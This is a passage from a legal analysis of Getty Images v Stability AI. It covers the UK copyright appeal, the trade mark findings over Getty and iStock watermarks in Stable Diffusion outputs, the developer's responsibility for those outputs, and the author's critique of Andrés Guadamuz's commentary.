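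*Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, doubts that whether a trained model is an infringing copy is a purely legal question, given Smith's findings of fact and Getty's concessions. That doubt is reasonable, because Smith's interpretation of the Act defeats Getty only if the weights have never contained a copy. But Getty conceded that they do not contain one, so its appeal depends on the meaning of "making" and "infringing copy".

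For the same reason, the appeal will not settle the argument about memorisation. Popple and Acton (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, expected the court to focus on the meaning of "infringing copy", and probably of "article", and not to address whether Stable Diffusion stores copies. The BPI, the trade body for British record companies, intervened in the appeal, which was still undecided in early December 2026.

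Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of gen AI* points out that if the court accepts Getty's reading, it will also have to decide whether making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty would be in a strong position there, because the UK's TDM exception does not cover commercial training. Smith has already found that Stability distributed several versions of the model in the UK and had the necessary knowledge.

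Even a complete victory for Getty would apply only to models that people in the UK download. A company could train on unlicensed photographs abroad, keep the model on foreign servers and send British users only the generated images, as Stability did with DreamStudio. The main risk would fall on companies that publish their model weights.

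## Watermarks, trade marks and who answers for an output

Getty succeeded at trial only on trade marks. Smith found that Stability had infringed Getty's marks because they appeared on some of the pictures Stable Diffusion generated. Guadamuz had generated such a picture himself in February 2023, and it led him to ask who is responsible when a model's output includes someone else's logo.

### The cinema picture

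Guadamuz asked for an old image of a cinema, added Getty's name to the prompt, and concluded that the model had memorised the logo but not a photograph. The expert evidence at trial supports him. The experts thought a model would probably have to be trained on many different pictures with a watermark before it could reproduce the watermark. If the watermark appeared on only one picture, repeated many times in the training data, they thought the model would memorise the whole picture.

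In a later edit to his December 2023 post on TechnoLlama, Guadamuz predicted that the case would depend on outputs if no training had taken place in the UK. He did not think the outputs infringed the copyright in specific works, "which is where trade marks and passing off come in". The edit was probably prompted by an exchange with a reader. In his reply to that reader, he admitted misreading the ruling and asked, "Am I passing off in the picture above?", since he had typed Getty's name himself.

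Getty had already dropped that question from the case. A court order of 1 November 2023 recorded that Getty would not rely on prompts containing its trade marks. In any event, Guadamuz was not passing anything off, because that requires a misrepresentation in the course of trade, and he had published the picture on a blog with the prompt and the words "Generated with Stable Diffusion" underneath. Responsibility is harder to assign when the user never asked for a logo.

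### Proving that anyone in the UK saw a watermark

Getty had to prove, separately for each version of the model, that at least one person in the UK had generated a picture with a Getty Images or iStock watermark. One watermark per brand and version was enough at this stage, and Stability did not argue that the numbers were too small to matter. Guadamuz calls this threshold "high" and says that Getty had to produce something a real user would mistake for its mark, but confusion was a later question.

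Even so, Getty struggled with its evidence. It had some watermarked pictures made by ordinary users, but often could not say which version of the model had produced them. It also ran experiments in which a witness, Ms Varty, gave the model captions from Getty's website, captions reworded by ChatGPT and prompts of her own. Smith disregarded most of the results because she saw no evidence that real users pasted in Getty captions. In a sample of 10,000 prompts from Stability's customers, only one, "a flower in the middle of the desert", matched five or more words of a caption.

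The judge accepted the pictures that Ms Varty had made with the phrases "vector art" and "news photo", because real people used those phrases. The evidence for "news photo" was thin and came mainly from a user's picture of Donald Trump in jail, made with version 1.5, a version that was not part of the case. From this and the experiments, the judge inferred that at least one British user of versions 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 2.1 had typed "news photo" and got a Getty watermark.

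Getty made 2,600 attempts to get a watermark from the later models, SD XL and version 1.6, and failed every time. A separate set of experiments produced four watermarks, but one of the prompts named Getty and the other three were captions or reworded captions. Stability's staff had seen many watermarks while developing SD XL. In March 2023 one of them called the problem a "blocker for launching", and wrote "Getty outta here" when a colleague reported more. Smith inferred that better filtering of the training data had solved the problem before release.

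Guadamuz ends his November 2025 post on TechnoLlama by joking that his cinema picture proves the ruling wrong. He had quoted Smith's finding that there was "no evidence of a single user in the UK" generating a watermark, but that finding covers only SD XL and version 1.6. He made his picture around 6 February 2023, two months before the first public version of SD XL and nine months before version 1.6. He says only that he used "older versions", which must mean a release from the version 1 or version 2 series. Smith found that British users of both series had generated Getty watermarks, so his picture is consistent with her ruling.

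### The three kinds of trade mark infringement

Getty's claim over the iStock mark succeeded under section 10(1) of the Trade Marks Act 1994, which covers identical signs used for identical goods or services. Signs count as identical if the differences are too small for an average consumer to notice. Getty's main example was a picture that version 1.2 made from the prompt "Vector art spaceship", with the iStock name repeated across the background and partly hidden by the ships. Stability argued that Getty's registrations could not cover a technology nobody had foreseen when Getty filed them. Smith disagreed because she read "digital imaging services" and "downloadable digital illustrations and graphics" as broad enough to include pictures made by AI.

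The Getty Images watermark failed the same test because of one extra letter. In Getty's best example from a real user, a Japanese temple garden made with version 2.1, the second word looked like "imaiges". Getty also had a picture of Barack Obama whose watermark was perfect except for a stray apostrophe. Smith would have treated it as identical, but she excluded the picture because Ms Varty had made it from a Getty caption. After seeing the draft judgment, Getty asked Smith to consider 17 more pictures made with "news photo" prompts. She refused because Getty had made no specific arguments about them at trial.

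Under section 10(2), where similarity is enough, Smith found a likelihood of confusion from the spaceships, the temple garden and an iStock picture known in the judgment as the Dreaming Image. She thought many DreamStudio users would take a watermark to mean that Getty had supplied the picture. More technical users would know a model had made it, but many might assume that Getty had licensed its photographs for training.

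One message supported Smith on confusion. In October 2022 an American user told Getty that one prompt put an iStock watermark on well over half of his pictures, and asked whether he could legally use them. When Getty replied that it had no connection with Stability, he said he had "kind of assumed as much". His reply weakens the message as evidence of confusion, though he had been unsure enough to write. Smith did not need such evidence, because a judge can decide that confusion is likely without it.

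To prove harm or unfair advantage under section 10(3), Getty also had to show that consumers' economic behaviour had changed or was seriously likely to change. It alleged that people would use Stable Diffusion to avoid paying for a licence. Smith pointed out that someone who did this and got a watermark would end up with another unusable picture. She also saw no sign that watermarks would keep spreading, because the later models had stopped producing them. She dismissed the section 10(3) claim entirely.

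The results under the first two subsections depended on the version and on how people reached it:

| Version | Access for which Stability answers | iStock watermark | Getty Images watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Developer interface; DreamStudio for 1.4 only | Infringement under 10(1) and 10(2) | No infringement found |
| 2.x | Download, developer interface and DreamStudio | Claim dismissed | Infringement under 10(2) for 2.1 only |
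| SD XL and 1.6 | All routes Stability offered | Claim dismissed | Claim dismissed |

Smith held that Stability was not directly liable for downloads of version 1 because the Munich research group had published that version on its own pages. Stability had paid for the computing power and linked to those pages, but this did not change her finding.

### Why the judge held Stability responsible

Stability argued that its users, not the company, made the pictures. This argument had some support from European trade mark cases, which hold that a business "uses" a sign only if it does so in its own commercial communication, plays an active part and has some control over the use. For example, Google did not use the trade marks that advertisers bought as search keywords, and Amazon did not use a perfume brand by storing bottles for an outside seller.

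Smith thought Stability had done much more than Google or Amazon. From version 2 on, Stability had trained the models, chosen the data and decided what to filter out. It also screened prompts and pictures on its own platforms. Getty's expert, Professor Farid, compared the model with Photoshop, where the user places every pixel. A Stable Diffusion user writes the prompt but cannot control what the model learned.

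Stability's argument that nobody wants a watermark on a picture also counted against it. Smith replied that if users neither want watermarks nor ask for them, it is hard to see how they control when one appears. Stability could have prevented the watermarks by removing watermarked pictures from the training data.

This reasoning is strongest for DreamStudio, where Stability ran the model and sent the user the result. It is less convincing for downloads of version 2, because a downloaded model makes its pictures on the user's own computer and Stability may never know that they exist. Smith held that Stability still puts pictures bearing the marks on the market, since it supplied the weights and the code, and its choice of training data led to the watermarks. That shows why Stability was to blame for the watermarks, but it shows less clearly that the pictures were Stability's own commercial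 communication.

Version 1 raises a different difficulty because Smith did not find Stability directly responsible for developing it. But she held that Stability took responsibility for the model, including its training data, by offering it through its own services. This is reasonable, since a shop can infringe a trade mark by selling goods that someone else made.

The judge's reasoning does not settle what happens when someone asks for a logo, as Guadamuz did. She accepted that users' views of who is responsible may depend on whether they "deliberately sought to generate" the picture. Someone who types "Getty Images" and gets the logo is also much less likely to think Getty supplied the picture.

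### Guadamuz on the user's part

In the comments on his 2023 post, Guadamuz wrote that there was "a point on involving the user", because the only people he had seen putting Getty's name in prompts were "trying to get some sort of gotcha". That is a fair objection to evidence made with such prompts, but it does not apply to watermarks that appeared when the prompt did not mention Getty, as happened to the users who asked for a Japanese temple garden or "two girls hugging".

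He also objected to holding Stability responsible when users upload their own pictures and get variations back, a situation he called "Amstrad territory". In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), the House of Lords held that a company selling twin-deck cassette recorders did not authorise its customers to copy music illegally. The comparison works for uploads because the user supplies the protected picture, as Amstrad's customers supplied the tapes. It is weaker for text prompts, where the user supplies only words and any protected material comes from the model.

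The Munich court relied on much the same distinction in GEMA's case against OpenAI. It held that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for reproducing song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. Users typed simple questions and did not control how the model was designed or how it generated text. The court contrasted ChatGPT with internet radio recorders, which earlier German cases had treated as neutral tools for private copying.

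In his TechnoLlama post on the Munich ruling, Guadamuz says he "strongly" disagrees with this part of it but gives no reasons. A reader asked why in March 2026, and the post shows no reply. His position is especially hard to assess because, 16 days before that post, he had praised Smith's judgment without mentioning that she had also held the developer responsible.

The two rulings can be distinguished because the trade mark issue was whose commercial communication the watermark was, while the German court had to decide who had reproduced the lyrics. GEMA's team also deliberately asked for the lyrics, and in some tests it set up a custom chatbot told to act as a "lyrics expert". Guadamuz could argue that a person who sets out to get a protected text should answer for the copy. But on the facts of the Munich case, the court's view is more persuasive than his unexplained disagreement, because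 OpenAI chose to train its model on the songs and a user who asks for lyrics does not supply them.

### The undecided passing off claim

In a note added to his 2025 post, Guadamuz says that Getty was "never close" to proving the misrepresentation that passing off requires, and that Smith therefore saw no need to consider the claim. This is wrong. She left the claim undecided because the parties invited her to, not because she thought it was weak.

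Smith's other findings suggest that Getty had a fair case on some of the elements of passing off. Stability admitted that Getty had substantial goodwill in the UK. Smith found that a significant proportion of users were likely to think that Getty had supplied certain pictures or licensed the training. That is close to a finding of misrepresentation, though the legal tests are not identical. Getty might have had more trouble proving damage, because it had little evidence that watermarks changed customers' behaviour.

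### "A win in name only"

Guadamuz called Getty's trade mark success "a win in name only", though Getty called the ruling a significant win. In practical terms he is largely right, because the infringement findings concern old models, and Stability has stopped offering versions 1 and 2 through its developer interface. Smith described her findings as "extremely limited".

Guadamuz makes the watermarks sound rarer than Smith did in her judgment. He writes that "most versions" never produced anything close to a recognisable watermark, although she found that versions 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1 had all produced them for British users. He also reduces Getty's success to "a couple of stray images". Those images were examples, and Smith said it was impossible to know how many similar ones existed. Stability conceded that watermarks from version 1 were "non-trivial" in number.

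Getty was partly to blame for this uncertainty. Stability held more than 243 million pictures that DreamStudio users had generated, but its lawyers said that transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be very expensive. Getty did not press for them, though Smith noted that Getty could have analysed a sample.

Guadamuz also says that the result is not enough to "redraw the law on AI-generated trade marks". A single High Court ruling on a few pictures may not do that, but it gives other trade mark owners a useful argument. Under the ruling, a developer can infringe through a logo that neither it nor the user wanted, and older registrations can cover generated pictures. Stability thought the findings important enough to seek permission to appeal, but Smith refused. A party can then ask the Court of Appeal directly, but the appeal heard in November 2026 was Getty's.
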